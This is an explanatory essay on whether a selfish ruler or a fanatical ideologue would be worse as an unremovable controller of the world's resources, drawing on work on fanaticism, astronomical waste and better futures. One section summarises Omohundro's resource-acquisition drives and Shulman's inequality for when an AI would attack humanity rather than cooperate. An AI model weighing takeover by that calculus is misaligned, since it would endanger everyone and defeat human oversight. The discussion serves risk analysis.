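# Fanatical Ideologues and Selfish Rulers as Controllers of Vast Resources

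## The two kinds of ruler and why they are compared

Control over most of the world's resources could one day pass to a single person or a small group, perhaps through advanced artificial intelligence. Much of the writing on this possibility is about how it might happen and how to prevent it. A narrower question is what such a ruler would want, and how much that would matter. It is useful to compare two motives, selfishness and ideological fanaticism, and ask which would be worse in a ruler nobody can remove. Selfishness here means the wish for a good life for oneself, and ideological fanaticism means the conviction that a doctrine must win, whatever the harm.

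The two hypothetical rulers each own nearly all the land, the factories, the machines that do the work, and in time whatever planets and stars those machines can reach. The selfish ruler wants a splendid, safe and endless life, so he orders palaces, doctors, guards who cannot take bribes, good company and a fortune for his children. The fanatical ideologue wants to create a world without unbelievers.

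The selfish ruler can satisfy even absurd desires with a small fraction of what he owns. He may leave the rest idle, give it away, or let other people use it as long as they stay outside his walls. The fanatical ideologue has nothing obviously left over, because as long as someone somewhere might still be thinking the wrong thought, he can use another telescope to look for them and another prison to hold them.

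Both rulers are caricatures, and much of the disagreement is about how closely real people resemble them. A selfish ruler might want all of humanity to worship him, which would take a lot to satisfy, and a fanatic might tire of his cause.

### Selfish, fanatical, malevolent

A selfish ruler is one whose final aims, the things he wants for their own sake, concern his own life: comfort, safety, pleasure, rank, fame, and family. He may still starve a province to pay for a palace, but he would accept the palace without the famine if he could get it that way.

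A fanatical ruler is certain of a doctrine, divides people into the good and the irredeemable, and accepts any means to make it prevail. He may well live simply, with few personal luxuries.

People often confuse selfishness with malevolence, so a third term is necessary. A malevolent person is high in narcissism (grandiosity and a hunger for admiration), Machiavellianism (cold manipulation), psychopathy (a lack of empathy and remorse) or sadism (pleasure in other people's pain), with or without a doctrine. David Althaus, who writes on the risk of extreme suffering in the far future, distinguishes malevolence from selfishness in the short post *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*. He lists "plain old selfishness" among the lesser worries, next to cognitive bias and philosophical confusion. Malevolence and fanaticism worry him more because both can resist any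 process of reflection meant to improve a person's values, and both can lead someone to put a positive value on another's suffering, whereas an ordinary egoist is indifferent to it.

Malevolence and fanaticism come apart too. Althaus and his co-authors, in the much longer essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, give the serial killer Ted Bundy as a malevolent man without an ideology, and point out that many fanatics commit horrors out of sincere moral conviction. Fanatics will often die for the cause, which is an odd thing for an egoist to do. Many people with malevolent traits also wish they were otherwise, while fanatics seem more likely to stand by their wish to do harm when they think it over. At the top of fanatical movements, though, the two usually meet. The essay names Stalin, Mao, Hitler and Pol Pot as leaders with strongly malevolent traits, and suggests that narcissism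 in particular may drive such men to invent doctrines or to repackage old ones. (These are diagnoses of dead men from the historical record, so they deserve some caution.)

The three terms therefore describe dimensions along which rulers vary. A dictator can want both statues of himself and an end to heresy, and may not know which he wants more. His ministers may be careerists who profess the creed to keep their salaries and half believe it after ten years. To understand a real ruler, it is useful to know which of his wants he would devote more resources to after satisfying those that require few.

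### Three marks of the fanatic

Althaus and co-authors define fanaticism by what they call the fanatical triad.

- **Certainty, both factual and moral.** The fanatic has found an infallible authority, whether a holy book, a leader or a party. Rudolf Hess declared that the Führer is always right, and a Khmer Rouge slogan described the organisation as one that cannot make mistakes. Doubt then becomes a sin as well as an error.
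- **A world split into good and evil people.** The in-group is sacred and everyone else is beyond redemption. The second category tends to grow: Stalin had Trotskyists shot, and ISIS murdered other Muslims for insufficient piety.
- **Any means allowed.** If victory brings utopia and defeat brings the triumph of evil, no act is too costly. Some fanatics go further and treat mercy as weakness and cruelty as a virtue.

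Each mark comes in degrees, and mild forms of all three are probably just human nature. The most dangerous cases, on this account, need a high level of every one. A "Bayesian Nazi" who held his views as probabilities could still change his mind, and hatred without a willingness to use violence does not lead to mass harm. The account also includes the claim that without hatred of an out-group there is no motivation for mass harm, which seems too strong. A man who is certain of his utopia and will do anything to reach it can kill millions merely because they are in the way, and regret doing so. Hatred would, however, give him a reason to keep hurting people who are no longer in the way.

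In *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* (2019), the philosopher Paul Katsafanas reaches a related account by starting from Locke, Hume, Shaftesbury and Kant. They broadly agreed that a fanatic is unwaveringly committed to an ideal, refuses to expose it to rational criticism, and claims some sanction for it beyond reason, such as a revelation. Katsafanas objects that this definition includes people who are not fanatics. Pope Francis appears to meet all three conditions, yet he preaches tolerance. An idealised Buddhist sage meets them to an extreme degree (Kant called the Taoists fanatics) but harms nobody. Katsafanas calls such people true believers.

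He adds four conditions that distinguish the fanatic from the true believer. The fanatic holds a *sacred value* and needs to hold it as sacred to keep his self unified. He thinks that other people's failure to accept the value threatens its standing, and he identifies with a group defined by shared commitment to it.

In psychology, a "sacred value" is a value that its holder refuses to trade for money or any other ordinary good. Even considering the trade makes him feel dirty. Katsafanas illustrates this with the Catholic Church and the philosopher Peter Singer. Both value human life highly, but Singer will weigh one life's prospects against other considerations, while the Church considers the weighing itself perverse.

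Katsafanas's central example of fanaticism is Charles Freeman, a Massachusetts farmer and mail carrier whose case a Boston medical journal described in 1880. Freeman came to believe that God was testing him as God had tested Abraham, and he stabbed his young daughter to death. He told his friends that she would rise on the third day. When she did not, he was untroubled, and explained that "day" in scripture has no fixed length. Katsafanas points out that Freeman's irrationality was local. Freeman was calm, and his point about scripture was rather clever. A fanatical ruler can likewise be immune to argument on one point and quite competent at everything else, including running a state.

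Freeman, however, does not fit one of the four conditions well. He killed because he thought God had ordered it, and the story shows little sign that he feared his neighbours' unbelief was damaging his values. Katsafanas allows for borderline cases and claims only that the conditions reinforce one another and dispose a person to violence. Unlike Katsafanas, the philosopher Tanesini argues that fanaticism need not be a failure of rationality, but she agrees that the fanatic sees his values as being in danger. On her account, the danger is that they will become unintelligible.

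For a ruler who already owns everything, that sense of danger matters most. Katsafanas distinguishes a threat to the *realisation* of a value from a threat to its *status*. Someone who cares about the environment needs other people's cooperation to keep the forests standing. That worry is about realisation, and enough power removes it. Someone who thinks a stranger's marriage devalues his own is worried about status, and power helps only if he uses it on the stranger. A ruler with this second kind of worry would still see an unbeliever on a distant moon as a problem, even one with no weapons or influence. The Amish, by contrast, keep their sacred values without asking the rest of the country to agree, so a ruler with their attitude might leave most of the galaxy alone.

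### Conviction, and another sense of the word

"Fanatic" is also an insult, and many reformers have been called one. John C. Calhoun told the United States Senate in 1836 that the abolitionists were waging a war of fanaticism. William Wilberforce had already answered the same charge by saying that if feeling the sufferings of his fellow creatures made him a fanatic, he was an incurable one.

A definition of fanaticism that included the abolitionists would be useless here, since it would turn the comparison between selfish and fanatical rulers into one between people who care about little and people who care about something. Althaus and co-authors use Martin Luther King Jr. to mark the line. King firmly held views that were radical for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, looked for allies across racial lines and rejected violence. He differed from the fanatic in how he saw his opponents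 and what he was willing to do to them, not in the strength of his conviction. In *Philosophy of Devotion*, Katsafanas similarly argues that devotion to a sacred value can be reasonable, and that a life of sustained commitment depends on it, though it can harden into fanaticism. As Katsafanas notes in *What's so bad about fanaticism?* (2024), philosophers have long disputed whether fanaticism proper can ever be good.

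Decision theorists use "fanatical" in an unrelated sense. They call an agent fanatical if, for every sure benefit *v* and every probability *p* above zero, however small, there is some prize *V* so large that he prefers a chance *p* of *V* to having *v* for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value with no upper limit on value is committed to this, because *V* can always exceed *v*/*p*. Offered a choice between saving one life for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving two trillion, he takes the gamble, because its expected value is two lives. A person can accept this reasoning without being certain of anything or hating anyone. The ideological fanatic often makes no such calculation and persists whatever the odds because he believes his cause is right.

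### Final aims and instrumental aims

The contrast between the two rulers depends on the difference between a final aim, which a person has for its own sake, and an instrumental aim, which he has because it leads to something else. A selfish ruler who shoots a rebel to stay safe would lose that reason if the rebel could not possibly hurt him. A fanatic who shoots a heretic because he believes heretics ought to die would still have his reason even if the heretic were harmless.

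Rulers' intentions are likely to matter more in the future than they have so far. Most deaths in history had little to do with what anyone wanted, since people died of infections, hunger, accidents and old age. Technology has greatly reduced deaths from disease and starvation since 1800, and Althaus and co-authors extrapolate this trend to "technological maturity", a stage at which civilisation has tremendous control over the physical world. Unintended harm should by then be easy to prevent, so most of the harm that remained would exist because somebody powerful chose it. Althaus and co-authors compare this focus on intention to the law's distinction between murder and manslaughter, since a person's intention is a better guide than the outcome to what they will do next.

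A reader commenting on Althaus's earlier post raised a decent objection to this. Althaus had hoped that better technology would let people act on their existing concern for animals with less sacrifice. The reader replied that factory farming is itself a technology, one that let people satisfy their taste for meat while doing more moral harm than before. He added that the cheapest way to make AI systems obedient might be to treat them terribly. Althaus agreed that technical progress gives no strong reason to expect better morals, and said he worried about such by-products more than most people in his field do.

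So indifference can do enormous damage for a long time. If a selfish ruler keeps a trillion minds suffering because they are useful to him, his motive doesn't make their suffering any less bad. But he has no reason to continue once he can get the same work done without it, and he might even accept a small payment to switch sooner. A ruler who thinks the minds deserve to suffer would still have reason to continue. How much weight to put on final aims therefore depends on how soon and how completely harmless methods replace useful cruelty, which nobody knows. The case for watching final aims is weakest for the next few decades and gets stronger over longer periods.

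### Ruling without people

Past tyrants needed many people to collect taxes, guard prisons and fire on crowds, and any of them could desert or demand more pay. AI systems that did this work would free a ruler from needing these people's labour or consent, and could also make it possible for a handful of people to seize power. Althaus and co-authors add that sufficiently advanced technology could let people cause large-scale harm without controlling a state, so one fanatic with a superintelligent AI might be dangerous even in a world without tyrannical governments. Only death ended the rule of Stalin and Mao, but radical life extension, or a working copy of a ruler's brain in a computer, might remove that limit.

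Much AI safety research aims to make AI do whatever its controller wants. An AI that reliably does so is *intent-aligned*. Such an AI would build the palaces and run the clinic for the selfish ruler, and it would find the unbelievers for the fanatical one without hesitation. In a 2023 interview quoted at length in Althaus's post, Holden Karnofsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, said that a world of capable AIs doing exactly what humans want is "very scary", because some humans intend nasty things and would still intend them if they knew more.

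One proposed fix is to have the AI act on what its controller *would* want after learning more and reflecting well. Althaus and co-authors doubt that this would help much. They imagine the leader of a theocracy who gets hold of a superintelligent AI in 2040, after a career of torture and executions. To tell him the truth, the AI would have to persuade him that his life's work was a string of pointless atrocities. Even on reflection, he might not want to hear that, and might much prefer an AI that changes the world to fit his beliefs. Asked what sort of person he wished he were, he might say a more devout one. The other fix is to align the AI with a set of principles instead of a person, which works only if someone sensible picks the principles. These arguments rest on imagined cases and on how fanatics have behaved under ordinary conditions, and no one has ever put a fanatic through idealised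 reflection. Still, the burden of proof seems to lie with anyone who expects the AI to improve its controller.

There are three competing views on how the two rulers compare. The first is that the fanatic is more dangerous, because abundance will satisfy a selfish ruler's wants, while a fanatic can always find more to do. The second is that a truly great future needs someone with moral ambition, so a ruler who wants only his own comfort would waste nearly all of its potential. The third is that the main problem is unchecked power, and that anyone who holds it will do terrible things with it, whatever their motives.

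## The view that the fanatic is the greater danger

The case against the fanatic has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A tiny share of a vast stock of resources meets everything a person wants for himself.
2. No share completes the work of a cause, because its demands grow with the means to meet them.
3. With mature technology, the world ends up the way its ruler finally wants it.
4. A ruler who already has what he wants gains little by fighting for more and loses little by trading some of it away.
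5. Therefore a fanatic in control would do more harm than a selfish man, and would leave less of the world for anyone else's purposes.

Premises 1 and 2 concern how much further resources are worth to someone who already has a lot of them. For the selfish ruler, their value *saturates*. It rises quickly over his first few palaces and then levels off, until another million stars add almost nothing. For the servant of a cause, it is closer to *linear*, so the last star matters about as much as the first. The selfish ruler can be vain and callous without weakening the argument, as long as his vanity and callousness use up only a small part of what he owns.

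### An argument first made about machines

Omohundro (2008) applied an early version of this reasoning to artificial intelligence. In *The basic AI drives*, he warned that an AI with a harmless goal might still behave harmfully. He argued that any sufficiently advanced system will tend to improve itself and acquire resources unless its designers explicitly counteract the tendency, since resources help with almost any goal.

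Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, replied that these drives are less threatening in an AI that might defeat humanity but could not count on it. Such an AI has to compare what it would get by cooperating with what it would get by attacking, and an attack can fail. Let *C* be the value to the AI of cooperating, *W* the value of winning, *L* the value of losing and *p* its chance of winning. Attacking is worthwhile only if

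*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *C*.

If we set *W* at 1 and *L* at 0, this becomes *p* > *C*. An AI that could get nine-tenths of what it wants by cooperating should therefore attack only if its chance of winning is better than nine in ten, while one that could get only a thousandth should attack if its chance is better than one in a thousand.

Shulman concluded that if nobody can make AI robustly safe, developers might still reduce the risk by building systems whose demands people could meet with few resources. People could also make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets from cooperating and what it gets from winning.

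The inequality holds for anything that has wants, including people. Sixteen years later, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cited Shulman's paper to support the claim that people's moral preferences in general seem "more scope-sensitive and resource-hungry" than their selfish ones. A scope-sensitive person cares about a thing in proportion to how much of it there is, so a million deaths trouble him far more than a thousand. If the claim is right, the selfish ruler resembles Shulman's easily satisfied AI, and the fanatic resembles the one that keeps wanting more. The inequality doesn't show which human wants level off, so the argument relies mostly on intuition and history for that.

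### A galaxy or two

In support of premise 1, Althaus and co-authors presume that most people would be quite happy with "only a galaxy or two", and that some especially frugal ones might manage with a single solar system. They are joking, but it is hard to name anything a person could want for his own comfort that would use up a hundred billion stars. Most egoists don't care about distant galaxies that nobody has settled, whereas a classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, sees them as an "astronomical waste".

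In a 2018 podcast, the philosopher William MacAskill imagined dividing the universe equally among ten billion people and guessed that each might get a thousand galaxies. An egoist who wanted two of them would have 998 left over.

The essay's notes cite the cryptographer Wei Dai, who expects selfish desires to be "fairly easily satiated" once everyone is much richer, after which "scalable" moral values would dominate the use of resources. They also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observes that we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. Both options come to one galaxy on average, so anyone who strongly prefers the certain galaxy must think the second galaxy is worth much less than the first.

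However, Bostrom's remark, as Althaus and co-authors quote it, is about human values in general, not only selfish ones. Taken at face value, it counts against premise 2 as much as it supports premise 1. If ordinary people's values as a whole are easy to satisfy, then so are most people's moral values, and the argument depends on someone with unusual moral values, which the fanatic is supposed to have.

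### Why a cause does not stop at enough

Most people are *satisficers*, who stop once they have something good enough. They compromise, do what is convenient and are happy to trade. Althaus and co-authors think fanatics are more likely to maximise and would ultimately aim to rearrange every atom in the universe to suit their ideology.

One reason comes from Jeremy Bentham, who is quoted in the essay. He argues that greed, lust and vengeance are restrained by other motives in the same person, such as piety, benevolence and honour. A greedy man may stop because he feels ashamed or wants his neighbours' good opinion. Fanaticism has no such restraint because it has "pressed conscience into service", so the fanatic feels guilty when he holds back. On this account, he need not want more than other people do, but he lacks what usually makes a person stop. Laziness is another of the usual restraints.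 A footnote to the essay points out that most people fail to follow harmful ideas to their logical conclusions partly because they can't be bothered.

Another reason is that a movement can keep finding new enemies to punish. In a *purity spiral*, members compete to prove their commitment through increasingly extreme measures, as they did in the French Revolution's Reign of Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution. Someone who proposes a mild punishment starts to look like a traitor, and the definition of an enemy widens. Althaus and co-authors think it possible, though far-fetched, that this could continue forever after total victory.

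They also cite the stated ambitions of fanatical movements: Hitler's thousand-year Reich, the global caliphate of Osama bin Laden and ISIS, and the communists' world revolution. By contrast, they suggest that the expansionism of present-day China and Russia may be satiable, since it focuses on territories those states claim on historical grounds, though they are unsure that either would stop there. The contrast is suggestive, but slogans are weak evidence of how much a movement would actually seek. Each of these movements had reason to exaggerate its aims to inspire followers and frighten rivals, and none won everything, so we can't observe what it would have done afterward.

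Premise 2 also combines two different kinds of demand. A missionary who values each additional convert equally has linear wants. Someone who wants there to be no heretics anywhere has *all-or-nothing* wants, which only complete control can satisfy. In principle, if he killed every heretic and could be sure that no more would appear, he would need no further resources, and the total he had used might be modest. But being sure would require continued surveillance, which would keep using resources.

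### Fussy preferences

A ruler can spoil a galaxy for everyone else without using any of it, by forbidding what others would do there. Althaus and co-authors describe fanatics' preferences as "fussy", meaning they rule out the great majority of ways the world could be. Many religious fundamentalists object to homosexuality, divorce, euthanasia and sex before marriage, and some also object to singing, most clothes and most books. In the early 1990s, Aimen Dean, who later spied on al-Qaeda for MI6, belonged to a strict study group in Saudi Arabia that banned *The Smurfs*. The group thought the cartoon promoted witchcraft, and that having only one female character among many males was part of a Western plot to encourage sexual freedom.

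A long list of prohibitions excludes more than it might seem to. Suppose a doctrine has twenty independent rules, each of which half of all possible societies would break. Only about one society in a million would satisfy all twenty (½ to the twentieth power). Real rules are not independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows how a doctrine whose rules each look fairly ordinary can condemn nearly every possible society.

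A sacred value can be compatible with an enormous variety of societies. Someone who treats human rights as sacred may refuse every trade against them, yet he demands only a few things, such as that people not kill or torture one another. Far fewer societies could satisfy a demand for total obedience to a long list of dogmas. So the danger depends on what a value demands as well as on how firmly someone holds it.

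Fussiness also explains why the fanatic would leave less for others even if they offered him good terms. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call two sets of values *resource-compatible* when the same resources can serve both. If one party cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they can build a single society of people who are both blissful and wise. No society could satisfy both Nazis and Jews, since Nazi ideology required that there be no Jews. A fanatic might also regard extremely happy digital minds, which do not exist yet, as abominations, and so prevent a future that many other people would consider the best available.

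### Carrying out an order

Premise 3, that outcomes will come to follow the ruler's final aims, rests partly on the fall in deaths from disease and starvation since 1800. Althaus and co-authors also expect advanced AI to make it easier for people to get what they want. Killing once had to be done in person. Later, the crew of the Enola Gay could destroy Hiroshima by releasing a bomb, though they probably could not have killed its inhabitants by hand. With a sufficiently powerful AI, carrying out a wish might take no more effort than answering a question about it.

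In a later exchange with readers, Althaus added that the subject of political disputes may change too. Much of politics today is about means, such as how to create jobs or make things more affordable. If abundance made those questions obsolete, the remaining disputes would be about what people ultimately want, and he thinks fanatics would then leave no room for change, trade or compromise.

The essay concedes in a note that evolutionary, economic and other structural forces will largely shape what powerful agents want. This weakens the premise in a world of competing states, where a ruler may have to adopt whatever aims help him survive. It weakens the premise less for a single ruler with no rivals, because nothing would force him to change his aims after his victory.

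### Aims that survive reflection

The argument depends largely on fanatics keeping their aims even after enough thought. If they tended to drop those aims, a selfish ruler and a reformed fanatic might be equally easy to live with in the long run. Althaus and co-authors think fanatics will tend to keep their aims. They imagine a theocrat who might rather have an AI change the world than correct his beliefs. They also cite Yigal Amir, who assassinated Israel's prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently in part to make predictions in the Torah come true.

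Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, was once more hopeful. In his original proposal for an AI that acts on people's idealised wishes, he suggested that a terrorist group capable of building an aligned superintelligence might also have the humility to aim it at deep moral principles and consult the whole world, instead of entering a list of commandments. Althaus and co-authors reply that the group could steal the technology. The Nazis built the V-2 rocket and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons without either regime becoming wiser.

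Someone might overcome the fanatic's resistance to reflection by telling him that if he is truly right, learning more can only prove it. He might then agree to a process that would in fact test his beliefs. Althaus and co-authors raise this idea but note that fanatics are skilled at fitting contrary evidence into their beliefs. They also say that many fanatics can eventually reform, so the claim that fanatics resist reflection describes a tendency at most.

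### More suffering, or less room for good

The conclusion combines two claims that need different support. The first is that a fanatic would leave less room for other people's ideas of a good world. Hungry or fussy aims are enough to establish this, even if the fanatic hates no one. A ruler who sterilised ten billion galaxies to keep them free of sin would cause no pain in them, but would prevent all the happiness that other people might have created there.

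The other claim, that a fanatic would cause more suffering, is harder to establish. A merely fussy ruler might prefer emptiness. Deliberate pain on a large scale requires a ruler who wants pain for its own sake, usually as punishment. Althaus and co-authors use a survey of attitudes to eternal punishment to argue that such wishes are not rare. They also mention asceticism. A movement that regards suffering as purifying might impose it on its own loyal members, and could continue after it had no enemies left.

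A fanatic who held 1% of the reachable universe would leave 99% for others, so he would reduce its potential for flourishing only slightly. But Althaus and co-authors think that 1% could contain astronomical suffering. Someone who cares mainly about preventing the worst suffering therefore has reason to fear even a fanatic with a small share, while someone who cares mainly about flourishing should worry more about one who controls everything.

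A sadist also wants others to suffer, so on the second claim he ranks near the fanatic. But the essay treats most malevolent people as self-centred and opportunistic, and one of its notes suggests that they are "probably more easily 'bought out'", for instance through trade. Presumably a man who enjoys hurting people would stop in return for something he enjoyed more. A fanatic who sees compromise as betrayal would refuse any such trade. This argument applies premise 4 to cruelty, and it is about as speculative as the claim that an egoist would settle for two galaxies.

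### What its defenders concede

Althaus and co-authors, who describe themselves as fans of utilitarianism, make their most important concession when they say that caring about every last galaxy is not itself a problem. Such scope-sensitivity, they say, is arguably a feature of genuine moral concern. Someone who is moved by one child's death but not by the millionth has stopped paying attention. A kind and thoughtful person might want resources as much as a fanatic does, so wanting them cannot be what makes the fanatic dangerous. Althaus and co-authors say that fanatics lack humility, moderation, concern for people who disagree with them, and moral limits on what they may do. Premise 2 therefore shows only that the fanatic will use whatever resources he has. The claim that he will use them badly has to rest on his other traits.

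Althaus also grants that zero-sum contests for status could become more common as scarcity declines. This is a problem for premise 1, because no amount of wealth lets everybody rank first. A selfish ruler who wanted comfort would soon be satisfied, but one who wanted to outrank every other being might never be.

It is also hard to decide who counts as a fanatic. A commenter on the essay, an Indonesian doctoral student in sociology, pointed to Indonesia's anti-communist massacres of 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and a million people with encouragement and intelligence support from the United States, which saw itself as defending liberal democracy. One co-author replied that the killings were largely the work of fanatical anti-communism, and that liberal principles give us the means to condemn them. Another commenter, himself a liberal, answered that communism probably also offers the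 means to condemn most communist crimes, and warned liberals against assuming that their own side's crimes have nothing to do with liberalism. The co-author may well be right about anti-communism, but if we identify fanatics by the atrocities they support, premise 2 becomes true by definition and tells us little about whom to keep away from power. We need a definition that identifies fanatics beforehand, by their certainty, their division of people into good and evil, and their willingness to use any means.

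People who think a great future needs moral ambition can accept and even welcome premise 2, since they want somebody to care about the distant galaxies. They dispute the step from premise 4 to the conclusion. A satisfied ruler may be willing to give up resources he does not need, but this does other people no good if nobody ever uses them. People who blame unchecked power dispute premise 3 instead. They think the outcome depends less on what the ruler ultimately wants than on whether anyone can stop him, and they doubt that a ruler who answers to nobody would stay as easy to satisfy as he is in premise 1.

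## The view that a great future needs moral ambition, and the danger of well-meant total visions

The selfish ruler would leave most of his galaxies alone, which is a point in his favour when he is compared with the fanatic, but leaving them unused could also be a terrible loss. If most of the good that could ever exist depends on somebody using distant resources well, a ruler who ignores them prevents nearly all of it, even if he never hurts anyone.

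Bostrom made the underlying argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Stars emit energy that nobody uses, and he estimated how many people it could support. Even counting only biological humans, he calculated that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies means losing more than ten trillion potential lives. He still advised against haste, because the stars will last for billions of years. Raising the chance that people eventually settle them by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) recounts that Bostrom made reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" for a utilitarian who adds up wellbeing and is neutral about risk.

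An existential risk, in his sense, threatens either extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. A selfish ruler could therefore cause an existential catastrophe without killing anybody, if nobody could ever remove him and he kept the rest of the universe empty.

### How narrow the target is

"No Easy Eutopia", an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse in the series *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), offers a way to put numbers on the loss. It assigns extinction a value of 0 and a "best feasible future", meaning the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. A future is "mostly great" if it is worth at least 0.5. By definition, a future worth exactly 0.5 is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

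They then describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. Most people would call that a triumph. But if value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, this future achieves almost none of the value that was possible. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society filling the whole Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of it.

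Size isn't enough either, because a vast civilisation could be wrong about what matters. It might fill the galaxies with machines that feel bliss but know nothing and love nobody, which would be a near-total loss if knowledge and friendship are part of a good life. But if only conscious experience counts, a rich civilisation of scholars and friends might be wasting its resources. A vast civilisation might also own its digital minds, or give them the vote and let them outnumber everyone else, and either could be a grave mistake.

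MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that such factors multiply, so one bad score can make an otherwise excellent future much worse. In their toy model, a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the product averages (½)⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others scores only about 0.034.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a "mostly great" future is hard to reach even on most views where value has an upper limit and a happy solar system already gets close to it. Such views fit ordinary intuitions, since few people would give up common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. But suppose we total good and bad things separately, and each total has a limit. If one happy star system takes us more than halfway to the limit for good, one star system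 of misery should take us more than halfway to the limit for bad. With some 10²² stars in reach, a civilisation that used one part in 10²² of its resources badly would fall short of "mostly great".

They call such views "fussy" because few futures come close to the best by their standards. The last section used the word slightly differently, for a ruler who forbids most of what others would do. They find one easygoing kind of view, which limits the value that humanity can add and lets goods cancel bads before applying the limit. They think it has serious problems, but anyone who holds it has little reason to complain about a selfish ruler under whom everybody lives well.

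So the charge of waste depends on a contested moral theory. The scale also assumes that we can rank any two futures, which a note to the essay calls "a very substantive assumption". A low score need not mean a bleak world. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one coauthor warns against picturing a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value as hollow, since our own world with all its pain removed might score no better.

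### Hitting the target without aiming at it

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, published by the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether a selfish ruler could still produce a great future by accident. Hardly anyone in history tried to make the whole world rich, yet people pursuing their own gain made it vastly richer. Self-interest might produce goodness in the same way.

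Self-interest would be enough for a great future if what is good for each person closely matched what is good overall. That is more likely if value lies in conscious experiences that people recognise as good when they have them. Even then, the best experiences might require minds so unlike ours that nobody could have them and remain the same person, so nobody would seek them out of self-interest. An egoist also has no reason to create happy people who are of no use to him, and may have reason to create digital servants with poor lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that self-interest could make the world staggeringly better than today and still miss most of what was possible.

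A surprising number of people who read their drafts were more hopeful. They thought that even a global dictator would, under good conditions, work out what is truly valuable and bring most of it about. If so, it would hardly matter whether he began as an egoist or a fanatic.

The essay's reply depends on whether there are objective moral facts. If there are, they will probably strike most people as strange, and a dictator could learn them and not care. Or he might suspect that learning them would change him, and make sure he never learned them. If there are no such facts, it is hard to see why different people would reach the same conclusions, however long they reflected. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which of a vast range of possible experiences are best, and on which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

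The kind of moral ambition therefore matters a great deal, and Forethought borrows a distinction from philosophy to separate two kinds. Someone who wants to do good *de re* wants a particular thing, such as helping the poor, and believes it is good. Someone who wants to do good *de dicto* wants whatever is best, and would change course if he learned he had been wrong about what that is. The two can act the same way for years. The fanatic's ambition is *de re*, because he has already decided what is good. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of people who might use nearly unlimited wealth to build endless temples to their favoured god. If they have the wrong god, or if temples aren't worth much, they waste the galaxies' resources as completely as an egoist would.

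The argument for moral ambition is awkward to use in the fanatic's defense. The narrower the range of great futures, the more value is lost under an egoist who doesn't aim for one. But a narrow range is also easy to miss, and a ruler who has stopped checking whether his vision is right will probably miss it.

### Values that can share the universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill put most of their hope in a different route, in which only some people come to see and want what is best, and trade with everyone else. Suppose most of humanity wants common-sense utopia and a small minority are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach. Each side would get almost everything it wanted, even if the utilitarians had started with very little.

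This bargain works because the two sides want different amounts. Other bargains would work because people want different places or differ in how soon they want things. Some groups could even serve two values with the same resources, as in the last section's society of the blissful and the wise.

Trade achieves much less between groups whose wants are all linear. If each group wants as much matter as possible put to its one favourite use, whatever one group gets is nearly always lost to the other. Similar values can make this worse. In the essay's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from trading with Claudia than with Bob, because no act of worship honours both gods. Rival fanatics may therefore have nothing to trade, even if they have a great deal in common.

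People can also bargain by making threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob pays her. Whether or not he pays, he ends up in a worse world than one without Alice. On moral views that weigh suffering heavily, a small share of resources spent carrying out threats could cancel most of the value of the future.

MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at 5–10% of the best feasible future, up from his earlier estimate of below 1%. The essay lists concentrated power among the main obstacles to doing better, because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the right values. In the extreme case of a single ruler, nobody else has anything to trade, so the result depends on what one person happens to believe.

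A person with strong moral views might conclude from this that he should take all the power he can, since the target is tiny and few others will ever aim at it. Forethought replies with some rough arithmetic. If nobody's values converge, and a lifetime of scheming multiplies your power a hundredfold, from a billionth of the world's total to a ten-millionth, then in the essay's example the future improves by about one part in a million of the value it would have if you controlled everything. If people's values do tend to converge, the future is already worth much more to you, and you could probably improve it by more than that through ordinary good works. This is a sensible reply to someone who is unsure which of the two worlds he lives in, but it doesn't work for someone who is sure that everyone else is wrong, or who could realistically seize everything.

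### The case against the benevolent fanatic

None of these essays argues in favor of an ideologue. In the introduction to *Better Futures*, MacAskill writes that committing today to a particular vision "would be a great mistake", since we have almost no idea what the best futures look like. He proposes aiming for *viatopia*, a state in which existential risk is low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions after careful thought. In a later essay, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he contrasts this with utopianism, which picks an ideal end-state and aims for it. He says utopianism "has a bad track record".

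In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper distinguished the utopian engineer, who tries to rebuild society to match a blueprint of the ideal state, from the piecemeal engineer, who looks for the worst evils of the day and tries to fix them one at a time. Popper thought the utopian method would lead to dictatorship even under a well-meaning ruler, since rebuilding a whole society requires a few people to hold great power for a long time. The rebuilding will also hurt many people, so the ruler has to learn to ignore complaints, and he then can't tell which ones show that his plan is failing. People also become afraid to tell him. Even a benevolent dictator therefore struggles to find out whether his measures are doing any good, and because he changes everything at once, he can't work out which change caused which result.

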